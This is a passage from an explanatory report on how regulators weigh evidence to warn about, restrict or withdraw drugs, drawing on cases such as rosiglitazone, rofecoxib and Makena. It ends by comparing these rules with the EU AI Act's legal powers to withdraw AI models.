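Confirmed cases of the infection rose from 42 by March 2010 to 372 by June 2013 and 664 by June 2016. The 2016 count, among about 152,500 patients, is a rate of more than 4 per 1,000, above the top of the 2006 confidence interval. One likely reason is that the risk rises after about two years of treatment, and people in the trials had taken the drug for only about 18 months on average. The interval accounted only for chance variation at that length of treatment.

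Natalizumab stayed on sale because it works well. *Real-world use of natalizumab in Austria* followed 1,596 patients, whose average annual relapse rate fell from 2.0 before treatment to 0.16 after a year on the drug. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because people tend to start a strong drug when their disease is at its worst. Five of the patients developed PML, and one died.

Doctors also learned to tell who was in danger, using a blood test that measures antibodies against the JC virus and gives the result as an index. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) reports these estimates.

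| Patient's test result | Risk of PML | Cases per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Positive, index below 1.5 | 1 in 5,882 | About 2 |
| Index above 1.5 | 1 in 855 | About 12 |
| Index above 1.5, after 2 to 4 years of treatment | 1 in 113 | About 88 |

The overall rate, 3.43 per 1,000 as of February 2024, is therefore far too high for a patient with a negative test and far too low for one in the last row. Patients need a new test about every six months because a negative result can change. In one study, 10.9% of patients who began with a negative result became positive during treatment. In Austria, a positive test was the most common specified reason for stopping the drug.

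The test helps only if doctors use it. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticizes the American program for not requiring doctors to report antibody results, and notes that some doctors do not order the test.

Newer drugs have since changed the comparison. Glenn and colleagues cite studies in which ocrelizumab prevented relapses about as well as natalizumab, and its risk of PML is orders of magnitude lower. For a patient with a negative test, switching would remove a risk of only about 1 in 10,000. For a patient with a high index, natalizumab is now hard to justify unless the alternatives are unsuitable.

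### Rosiglitazone: two decisions on the same evidence

Nobody doubted that natalizumab could cause PML, but with rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, regulators had to weigh a harm they could neither prove nor rule out. The FDA approved the drug in 1999 to lower blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The EU approved it in 2000, but only for patients for whom older drugs had not worked or were unsuitable.

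In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials of rosiglitazone, with 27,847 patients. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high with rosiglitazone as with a placebo or other treatments (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds of death from heart and blood vessel disease were 1.64 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.98 to 2.74, so chance could explain the difference.

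The evidence had obvious weaknesses. The result rested on only 158 heart attacks, and the trials were not designed to study heart disease. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the increase was no longer statistically significant when other researchers used different statistical corrections. Critics also pointed out that the absolute increase in risk was only 0.2 percentage points, according to *The Landscape of Glucose-Lowering Therapy and Cardiovascular Outcomes*. That gives a number needed to harm (NNH) of about 500. But at that rate, the roughly 600,000 Americans taking rosiglitazone in 2010 would have had about 1,200 extra heart attacks.

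An FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 in July 2007 that the data supported an increased risk from rosiglitazone, and then almost unanimously to keep the drug on the market (Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA advisory panel votes to keep rosiglitazone on market*). *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012) describes a disagreement among the agency's staff. The office that reviews new drugs thought the evidence was too weak for a withdrawal. The office that monitors drugs after approval wanted rosiglitazone withdrawn because it considered the possible harm serious enough to outweigh the uncertainty. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, kept it on sale with a stronger warning, and the EMA also kept it on sale.

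By 2010 both agencies had more data, including the final results of RECORD, a large trial that European regulators had requested when they approved the drug. RECORD compared rosiglitazone with two standard types of diabetes drug, metformin and sulfonylureas, and found no increase in deaths from cardiovascular disease. Patients on rosiglitazone had more heart attacks, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. European regulators considered these results inconclusive, because few patients had heart problems and everyone knew who was taking which drug. Nissen and Wolski updated their analysis and again found more heart attacks. The FDA's advisers split almost evenly over whether to take mild, moderate or extreme action (BioCentury's *FDA's Avandia problem* (2010)).

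On September 23, 2010, the EMA recommended suspending rosiglitazone until the company could identify patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks (EMA's *European Medicines Agency recommends suspension of Avandia, Avandamet and Avaglim* (2010)). The FDA announced the same day that it would keep the drug available, through a restricted program, to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other medicines.

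### Why the agencies disagreed

The FDA's head, Margaret Hamburg, said there was "substantial alignment" between the agencies on the risk (Los Angeles Times' *FDA to limit access to diabetes drug Avandia* (2010)). Their published reasoning supports this. Woodcock wrote in a memo that the evidence of harm was "not robust or consistent" but that nothing reliable refuted it (quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*). Blind, Dunder and colleagues (2010) say much the same in *Rosiglitazone*, a personal account by European regulators.

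The agencies differed more over what to do while they were in doubt. The EMA required the company to show that some group of patients would do better on rosiglitazone. The FDA was willing to leave the drug available to patients with few other options, even though nobody had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks for them.

They also disagreed about the value of having one more drug available. The EMA's advisers could not identify any patients who would do better on rosiglitazone than on pioglitazone, a closely related drug, so they saw little reason to accept even an uncertain risk. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen made a similar argument for a US ban. David Graham, an FDA safety expert, added that patients stayed on this type of drug for only about four months on average. If they stopped before getting any long-term benefit, he said, "all you are buying is the risk"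 (Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*).

Finally, the agencies expected different results from further restrictions. A study of British medical records estimated that about 8% of rosiglitazone patients had heart conditions that should have ruled out the drug. European regulators concluded that tighter rules were not a practical solution. The FDA could control distribution more strictly, and Hamburg attributed the different decisions to the agencies' different legal powers. Pouwels and van Grootheest point out that this cannot be the whole explanation. The FDA's decision implied that the drug did more good than harm for some patients, but the EMA could not identify any such group.

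### The second look at RECORD

The FDA also ordered independent experts to search the RECORD patients' files for heart attacks and deaths that the trial had missed. At the same time, it ended TIDE, a trial designed to compare rosiglitazone directly with pioglitazone, as MDedge reported.

The Duke Clinical Research Institute did the review and confirmed the original findings. In November 2013 the FDA said its concern was "considerably reduced" and ordered certain restrictions removed (American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013)). It ended the special program in December 2015. Few people expected this to revive the drug, and Nissen attacked the decision in an article subtitled "a case of regulatory hubris."

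The review does not show that the EMA made a mistake. The trial it reexamined compared rosiglitazone with metformin and sulfonylureas, so the review could not identify patients who would do better on rosiglitazone than on pioglitazone. The trial also had few heart attacks, and rereading the records could not make up for that. If rosiglitazone was no more dangerous than pioglitazone, the suspension probably did most European patients little harm, because they could take pioglitazone instead. The TIDE trial might have answered the question that divided the agencies.

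### Whether structured judgment hides the trade-offs

Critics say these methods leave the most important step unexplained. Pouwels and van Grootheest conclude that the weight given to rosiglitazone's benefits and risks "seems mainly a subjective decision." The EMA announced that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks, but did not say how many extra heart attacks would cancel out better control of blood sugar. Without such a figure, outsiders cannot check whether the agency treats similar drugs alike.

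Regulators accept part of this criticism. The FDA's guidance says that the assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment." They reply that a fixed structure makes the judgment clearer and more consistent, because reviewers have to record their evidence, doubts and reasons. Past practice was worse. In a 1995 approval of a cancer drug, for example, the committee said little more than that the data were sufficient (Kouroumalis, 2017, *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table*).

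An effects table shows what the regulator weighed, but not how much each effect counted. The FDA was more explicit after the rosiglitazone dispute, when it proposed numerical limits on the risk ratio for heart and blood vessel problems with new diabetes drugs. The upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8 before approval and below 1.3 in later studies. In the 2007 analysis of rosiglitazone, the upper end for heart attacks was 1.98. The FDA's limits did not specify how much benefit would justify a given risk, but they let companies know in advance how much uncertainty about harm the agency would accept.

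## From warning label to withdrawal

Once a regulator has judged that a drug's balance of benefits and risks has changed, it has six main options under American law. The more severe ones generally require stronger evidence, a more senior decision-maker or a longer procedure.

| Action | Who decides | What the evidence must show | How fast | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety communication | FDA | Nothing in particular; the FDA can publish while it is still investigating | Days, if necessary | No formal appeal |
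| Label change | FDA, after talks with the company | Reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant hazard | About 90 days if the company resists | Appeal inside the FDA |
| Boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label | FDA, after talks with the company | The same, usually for a hazard that can kill or seriously injure | About 90 days if the company resists | Appeal inside the FDA |
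| Restricted-use program | FDA | The benefits will outweigh the risks only with the program | The company has up to 120 days to propose one | Dispute process inside the FDA |
| Suspension | The Secretary of Health and Human Services | An "imminent hazard to the public health" | Immediately | A fast hearing afterward |
| Withdrawal | FDA, after offering a hearing | The drug is unsafe, is no longer shown to be safe, or lacks good evidence that it works | Months or years if the company fights | A federal appeals court, within 60 days |

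The test for a new warning is fairly easy to meet. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* notes that the phrase "reasonable evidence of a causal association" is open to interpretation, which gives the FDA a lot of discretion. The agency has been able to order label changes only since 2007. Before then, it had to negotiate the wording with the company, which could take more than a year.

A restricted-use program can require doctors to take training or patients to join a register, as natalizumab's does. The FDA can impose one on a drug already on sale if new safety information justifies it.

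### The American test for withdrawal

Section 355(e) of title 21 of the U.S. Code requires the government to withdraw a drug's approval, after notice and the chance of a hearing, if it finds any of the following:

- experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe for its approved use;
- new evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe";
- new information leaves a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works;
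- the company's application contained an untrue statement of a material fact;
- the company ignored a notice to file its patent information.

The FDA can therefore withdraw a drug when new evidence removes the grounds for believing it safe, even if the agency can't prove that the drug is dangerous. Suppose some of the painkiller's users develop liver failure, and the FDA can't tell from the available studies whether the rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 500. It couldn't prove the higher rate, but it could argue that nobody has shown the painkiller to be safe.

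The company can appeal, but the court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The withdrawal stays in force during the appeal unless the court orders otherwise. If the facts later change, the law requires the government to restore the approval.

### Phenformin and the emergency power

An ordinary withdrawal can take so long that many people are injured before the drug's approval is withdrawn. The law lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services suspend an approval at once and hold the hearing afterward, but only if the drug poses an imminent hazard. The Secretary cannot delegate this decision to the FDA.

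A Secretary first used the power in 1977, against the diabetes pill phenformin. The drug could cause lactic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that killed about half of the people who developed it. In October 1976 the FDA's advisers unanimously recommended removing phenformin, and in January 1977 its label changed. That April a consumer group asked the Secretary, Joseph Califano, to suspend it. He did so in July and gave doctors and patients 90 days to arrange other treatment.

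The evidence was imprecise. FDA staff estimated that between 0.25 and 4 of every 1,000 users developed lactic acidosis each year, a 16-fold range. They expected phenformin to kill between 4 and 60 people a month. The ordinary procedure would have taken another 6 to 12 months, and the Secretary's order put the likely deaths in that time at anywhere from 10 to 700. Califano considered five things:

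- how severe the harm could be while the ordinary procedure ran its course;
- how likely that harm was;
- what would happen to current patients if they suddenly lost the drug;
- how likely the ordinary procedure was to end in withdrawal anyway;
- whether anything else could protect the public.

Califano could act without knowing which end of the range was right, because even the lowest estimate meant about ten deaths and most patients had other treatments.

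A group of doctors and patients sued, arguing that the power was meant for crises and that there was no emergency because much of the data was old. In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), the federal District Court for the District of Columbia refused to block the suspension. It held that a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the ordinary procedure was enough. It also held that old data could support an emergency finding if a new analysis had just revealed the size of the risk, and that disagreement among respectable scientists did not by itself make the decision arbitrary. The court accepted the 90-day delay and a plan to keep supplying phenformin to the few patients who needed it.

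Later Secretaries have been reluctant to use this power. In 1984 the same consumer group asked for a ban on phenylbutazone, an anti-inflammatory drug. Secretary Margaret Heckler refused and instead chose new warnings that made the drug a last resort, according to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*.

### Who has to prove what

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that contests the withdrawal of its drug at a hearing has the burden of proving that the drug is safe or effective, whichever is in dispute.

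But the FDA has to produce evidence first. The leading case concerned DES, a hormone that farmers implanted in the ears of cattle to make them gain weight. DES can cause cancer. In 1973 a government study found traces of DES or related substances in cattle 120 days after implantation. The FDA received the results on April 16 and withdrew its approval on April 27, without a hearing.

In *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (1974), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the decision. The court said the FDA should have shown the manufacturers the results and let them respond. The manufacturers argued that impurities in the special radioactive implants used for the study had produced the traces, and that the traces might be harmless anyway. The court held that the FDA had to present evidence that ordinary implants left residues and that the residues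 might be dangerous before the manufacturers had to prove the implants were safe.

This division of the burden is reasonable. The company knows its product best and profits from it, so it should have to answer serious doubts. If it also had to answer weak ones, an approval would be worth very little.

### Why most withdrawals are voluntary

*Marketing Authorization Transfers, Renewals, and Administrative Changes*, from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, describes FDA withdrawals without the company's cooperation as "relatively rare." The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, sets out the usual procedure in *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*. The FDA tells the company that a problem is serious enough to take the drug off the market, and asks it to waive its right to a hearing and stop selling the drug. If the company agrees,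 the FDA publishes a notice that briefly summarizes both sides' reasons.

Both sides gain from this. The FDA gets the drug off the market without a hearing that could take years. The company avoids a public examination of its drug's dangers, which injured patients' lawyers could use against it, and limits new injuries it might have to pay for.

"Voluntary" therefore describes the formal procedure better than the company's wishes, and it makes withdrawals hard to count. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counts 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026, and attributes 88 removals to manufacturers and 78 to the FDA. Many of the manufacturers' removals were purely commercial, while others followed safety problems. The classification is also doubtful in places, such as where it treats the painkiller rofecoxib as banned by the FDA, although its maker withdrew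 it.

### The European test

EU law requires regulators to suspend, revoke or change a drug's authorization if the drug is harmful or ineffective, if its risks outweigh its benefits, or if its contents differ from what the company declared. National agencies make this decision for drugs they authorized. The European Commission makes it for drugs with an EU-wide authorization, after advice from the European Medicines Agency. A company has two months to challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court.

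The same test covers suspension and permanent revocation, so European regulators can suspend a drug without declaring an emergency. American law reserves this middle option for imminent hazards. The difference helps explain why European regulators suspended rosiglitazone while the FDA restricted it.

The EU has a faster procedure for urgent cases. A member country can suspend a drug on its own territory immediately, but it must inform the other countries and the EU authorities by the next working day. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee then has 60 days to recommend what the whole EU should do.

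In Europe, the authority has to justify a withdrawal, but it does not need certainty. In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about several weight-loss drugs, an EU court required "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about a drug's safety or effectiveness. Such evidence is enough even if scientists have not settled the question. In practice this is close to the American rule, which allows withdrawal when new evidence means a drug is no longer shown to be safe.

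The EU has negotiated a new pharmaceutical law to replace the acts that contain these rules. In July 2026, the law firm Bird & Bird wrote in *EU pharma package transitional provisions* that it expected formal adoption in the last quarter of the year and that most of the substantive parts would apply only later. An article on Mondaq gives late 2028 as the expected date of full application. Until the new rules apply, regulators will keep using the current tests.

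### What evidence has been enough

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reviews products that at least one country withdrew between 1953 and 2013. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson recorded the best evidence of harm available before each product's first withdrawal, and found that most withdrawals were based on case reports.

| Best evidence before the withdrawal | Products | Share |
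|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 6 | 1.3% |
| Randomized trial | 27 | 5.8% |
| Cohort or similar study | 43 | 9.3% |
| Case reports or similar evidence | 330 | 71.4% |
| Reasoning from how the drug works | 56 | 12.1% |

The review includes only withdrawn products, so it cannot show how often regulators received similar case reports and left a drug on sale. It therefore does not establish how many reports are enough to justify withdrawal.

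The share of withdrawals based mainly on case reports has fallen over time. It was 85% for products launched in the 1950s, 64% for those from the 1990s and 35% for those from 2000 to 2008. The last figure is 9 of only 26 products, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 56%.

The median delay between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years. It was three years for drugs launched after 1960, but part of this improvement arises because the review misses slow withdrawals of recent drugs. A drug launched in 2005, for example, could appear in the review only if a country withdrew it within eight years. Drugs whose side effects were reported sooner were not withdrawn any faster afterward.

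Countries often disagreed about withdrawals. Of the 462 products, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. *Lactic acidosis induced by phenformin is still a public health problem* (Enia, Garozzo and Zoccali, 1997) described one consequence, continuing cases in Italy twenty years after the United States removed the drug.

Withdrawals are a small share of regulators' responses to safety evidence. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) followed 603 potential safety signals that the FDA found in its database of reports and published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 of them. It took no action on 91 and acted on the other 322, nearly always by changing a drug's label.

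This 78% rate of action is far higher than the few percent of potential signals that led to label changes in the 2024 European figures. The two lists probably start at different stages. The European figure includes everything staff reviewed, whereas the FDA publishes signals that have already passed some scrutiny.

Dhodapkar and colleagues also checked whether published research supported the FDA's decisions. They found relevant studies for 57 of the resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, but at least one study supported the FDA's decision in only 17 of these cases. Either the FDA had evidence that it did not publish, or it often acted on little more than the reports. The second explanation is plausible, since about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous reports, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. Acting mainly on reports may be good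 policy for a label change, because a mistaken warning usually does much less harm than a mistaken withdrawal.

Studies that follow drugs from approval find the same pattern. Downing and colleagues (2017), whose results katheride reproduces in *Hot Topics*, tracked 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. The drugs received 61 new boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, and 3 were withdrawn for safety reasons. About a third had at least one of these events, and the first typically came 4.2 years after approval.

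The FDA grants accelerated approval on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, while a further trial continues. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way later had a safety action. This share is higher than Downing's partly because it includes ordinary label warnings. Six drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

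### Troglitazone and whether doctors follow warnings

Label changes do little good if doctors ignore them. The best-known example is the diabetes drug troglitazone, which went on sale in the United States in 1997 and soon caused liver failure in some patients. Its British distributor withdrew it that December. The FDA kept it on the market but had the company strengthen the label four times between late 1997 and mid-1999. The label told doctors to test patients' livers regularly, eventually every month for the first year.

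David Graham, the FDA expert who later argued against rosiglitazone, and his colleagues checked whether doctors did this. Their study, published in 2001, used insurance records for 7,603 patients who started troglitazone at different times.

| Liver testing | Result |
|---|---|
| Patients tested before starting, before any FDA recommendation | 15% |
| Patients tested before starting, after four rounds of warnings | 45% |
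| Patients tested after one month on the drug, after four rounds of warnings | 33% |
| Patients tested after five months on the drug, after four rounds of warnings | 13% |
| Patients who had every recommended test by the third month, in any period | Under 5% |

The warnings had some effect on the first test but very little on the repeated testing that was supposed to make the drug safe. Even perfect testing might not have been enough, because some patients went from a healthy liver to irreversible damage in less than a month.

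The company withdrew troglitazone in March 2000 at the FDA's request. By then two similar drugs, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, offered the same benefits with less danger to the liver, which lowered the threshold for withdrawal. But both drugs had been on sale since the previous summer, and the FDA could have learned much earlier that its warnings were failing if it had checked how many patients got liver tests after each warning.

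Warnings against particular combinations of drugs can fail as well. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other drugs. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning, and the company wrote to doctors across the country. Smalley and colleagues (2000) compared prescriptions at three sites before and after these warnings. The share of users who should not have been taking cisapride fell by two percentage points at each site, from 26% to 24%, 30% to 28% and 60% to 58%. The company ended ordinary sales in the United States in 2000.

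Other warnings have changed prescribing a great deal. Dusetzina and colleagues (2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings and found that their effects varied widely. Advice to monitor patients tended to produce small or short-lived improvements. Warnings about one group of patients sometimes reduced prescriptions for other groups too. An instruction to stop using a drug is probably easier for doctors to follow than one to remember a test every month.

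A regulator should therefore not assume that a warning has reduced risk until someone has measured its effect. If the painkiller's label tells doctors to test every patient's liver but only 5% of patients get all the tests, the regulator should weigh the drug's benefits against nearly the full risk.

### Rofecoxib and the cost of waiting for proof

Merck began selling rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, in 1999. It relieved pain about as well as older drugs. In the VIGOR trial, published in 2000, about 8,000 people with arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Rofecoxib led to half as many serious stomach problems than naproxen, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen. If the two drugs were equally safe for the heart, a split at least this unfavorable to rofecoxib would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

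The dispute was about the cause. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart, in which case rofecoxib might be harmless. For that to be true, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, while aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. A placebo-controlled trial designed to study heart attacks could have settled the question, but Merck did not run one. The FDA and Merck negotiated over the label until April 2002, when information about the heart risk was added, but no boxed warning.

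The evidence for withdrawal came from APPROVe, a trial Merck had started to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. It compared the drug with a placebo in 2,586 people. Those on rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 people per year, compared with 0.78 on the placebo, a ratio of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). There was about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide in September 2004.

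Jüni and colleagues later combined the trials in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, the data showed 2.3 times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with other treatments or a placebo (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Regulators could have acted on this evidence almost four years before the drug's withdrawal.

The case for withdrawing rofecoxib completely is less clear. Some patients with a high risk of stomach bleeding and a low risk of heart disease may have been better off with it. In February 2005 the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 that it could return to the market, although Merck never brought it back. But most users could have taken something else, so a long wait for certainty was hard to justify. Restricting the drug in 2000 to patients who could not tolerate other painkillers, and ordering a proper heart trial, would have done little harm if the suspicion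 had turned out to be wrong.

### Makena and the cost of a contested hearing

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, was hard to remove for a different reason. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, based mainly on a trial of 463 women who had previously given birth early. In that trial, 36% of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on a placebo. The FDA required the company to confirm the benefit in a second trial.

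The second trial of Makena, with about 1,700 women, found no benefit. In the treated group, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% in the placebo group, and serious complications in the babies were about equally common in both groups. Failure to confirm a benefit is a ground for withdrawing an accelerated approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal procedures* lists this ground for biological products, and a similar rule covers drugs like Makena.

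Removing it still took four years:

1. In March 2019 the company announced the failed trial.
2. In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal.
3. In October 2020 the FDA proposed withdrawal, and the company asked for a hearing.
4. In October 2022 the hearing took place, and the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal.
5. In April 2023 the FDA withdrew the approval, effective immediately.

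The company argued that the second trial had mostly enrolled women at lower risk, many of them in Russia and Ukraine, and that the drug might still help women in the United States at higher risk. This was possible, but nobody had shown it. Some doctors were also reluctant to lose Makena because no other drug was approved for the same purpose. But an ineffective drug is no better than none, and Makena carried risks such as blood clots.

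The procedure caused most of the delay. The company could keep selling the drug while the hearing was pending. The FDA's emergency power did not apply, because an ineffective drug with modest risks is not an imminent hazard. In December 2022 Congress replaced the formal hearing with a faster process for drugs that have accelerated approval, in which the company can meet the head of the FDA and file a written appeal. Congress also let the FDA require companies to have the confirmatory trial under way before approval.

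### Two fast decisions in 2025

Regulators can act within weeks when a few cases are severe and persuasive. Ixchiq is a weakened live-virus vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. In spring 2025, after reports of serious illness in older people, the European Medicines Agency temporarily stopped its use in people aged 65 and over, and American agencies recommended a pause for those aged 60 and over. The European agency lifted its age limit in July, and the FDA lifted its pause on August 6 with stronger warnings. On August 22, after several more reports, the FDA suspended the vaccine's American license.

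According to the FDA, one patient had died of a brain infection in which tests found the vaccine's own virus. A single case like this can be enough to prove that a vaccine caused harm. But it could not settle whether the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, which depends on how likely people are to catch chikungunya. Few Americans are exposed to it at home, whereas a vaccine with the same risks may save lives during an outbreak elsewhere.

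The FDA could suspend Ixchiq's license without the Secretary because different rules apply to vaccines and other biological products. The head of the FDA needs only reasonable grounds to believe that a reason for revoking the license exists and creates a danger to health.

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in June 2023 and widened its use a year later, according to Prometrika's *What is FDA's authority to revoke an approval*. Its label already warned of serious liver injury when two teenage patients who could no longer walk died of liver failure in the first half of 2025. Sarepta, its maker, stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk. An adult then died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy.

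On July 18 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused, then agreed three days later. On July 28 the FDA let shipments resume for patients who could still walk, after concluding that the death of a boy in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment. In November it added a boxed warning and limited the approval to patients who can walk.

The pause gave the FDA ten days to examine one death, and the delay did only modest harm to patients because their disease progresses over years. A similar pause would be much riskier for a drug that people need every day. Pausing Elevidys also cannot help anyone already treated, because doctors give it only once and cannot reverse the treatment.

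### The harm from alarms

Warnings can harm people too, even when the risk is real. In October 1995 British regulators warned that certain newer contraceptive pills carried about twice the blood clot risk of older ones. The absolute risk was small, roughly 25 to 30 cases a year per 100,000 women instead of 15. The risk during pregnancy was higher, about 60 per 100,000. Many women stopped taking the pill anyway. Abortions in England and Wales rose from about 154,000 in 1995 to 168,000 in 1996. Other causes may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the warning caused much of the increase. A message that gave the absolute numbers and told women to keep taking their pills until they had seen a doctor might have prevented some of the increase.

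The evidence on antidepressants is more disputed. In 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning because, in trials with about 4,400 children and teenagers, about 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. None of the patients had killed themselves. Lu and colleagues (2014) found that antidepressant use among teenagers then fell by about 31% relative to the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22%. They found no change in suicides. They concluded that the warnings and the news coverage may have left depressed teenagers without treatment. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts.

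Bendectin is a clearer case of a needless alarm. It treated nausea in pregnancy, and its maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. Bindel and Seifert include its ingredient doxylamine in their count of removed drugs. Large studies found no increase in birth defects, and the FDA later determined that Bendectin had not left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons. After it was gone, hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy rose. American women had no approved drug for nausea in pregnancy again until 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name.

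## Who can withdraw an AI model, and on what grounds

Regulators and courts have spent decades working out what evidence justifies ending a drug's sale. The European Union has had a comparable power to withdraw AI models only since August 2026. The United States has no law written for this purpose, so its agencies have to rely on export or consumer protection laws. The table shows the main powers over a model already in use, as of December 2026.

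| Power | Required showing | Who has to prove it | Speed | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | The European Commission has to give its reasons | No set timetable; the company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond | EU courts |
| EU interim measure | An urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the AI Act | The European Commission | Potentially days | EU courts |
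| US export-control letter | A risk that the export rules cover | The company has to obtain a license | Immediate | A lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| US consumer protection order | An unfair or deceptive business practice | The Federal Trade Commission | Months or years, unless the company settles or a court steps in | A federal appeals court |
| The developer's own decision | Whatever the developer chooses | Nobody | Hours | Customers have only their contracts |

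### The European power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission's AI Office does the daily work. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

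Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the company.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member countries.
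3. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to obey the Act, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal doesn't have this condition and only has to be "necessary and appropriate", a test that applies to every measure in the article. Read literally, the article requires better evidence to demand a new safety filter than to take the whole model off the market.

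A court would probably not read it that way, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The court might borrow the standard of "solid and convincing evidence" from the drug cases. But no court has yet ruled on the question, and Article 93 does not require the Commission to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, as EU drug law does.

For AI systems, the Act also distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which gets the product back from those who have it or disables it. A developer that switches off a model it hosts does both at once, but nobody could recall the copies of an open-weight model.

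The Act does not assign the burden of proof. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, companies have the procedural rights that EU law gives to makers of other products. An authority must therefore state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In urgent cases it can act first and hear the company afterward. Since the Commission has to give grounds, it will need to produce some evidence before the company has to answer. An American court required much the same of the FDA in the dispute over cattle implants.

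Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Many cases may end this way, for the same reasons that most drug withdrawals are voluntary.

If the company refuses a request, the Commission cannot switch off the model, but Article 101 lets it fine a company that intentionally or negligently ignores the request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. A company with €30 billion in turnover could be fined at most €900 million. If its model brought in €100 million a week, it would make that much in nine weeks. Such a company could gain by delaying, though it would risk further fines and the loss of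 its customers' trust.

The company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's Court of Justice. Under Recital 169, the court can review every decision the Commission makes under the Act, and it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A lawsuit does not normally suspend the decision unless the court orders it, so a model could stay off the market while the case continues.

### Acting before the investigation is finished

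The Commission gained a faster option in July 2026, when it adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a "prima facie" finding that the company broke the AI Act, meaning that the evidence appears sufficient before a full investigation.

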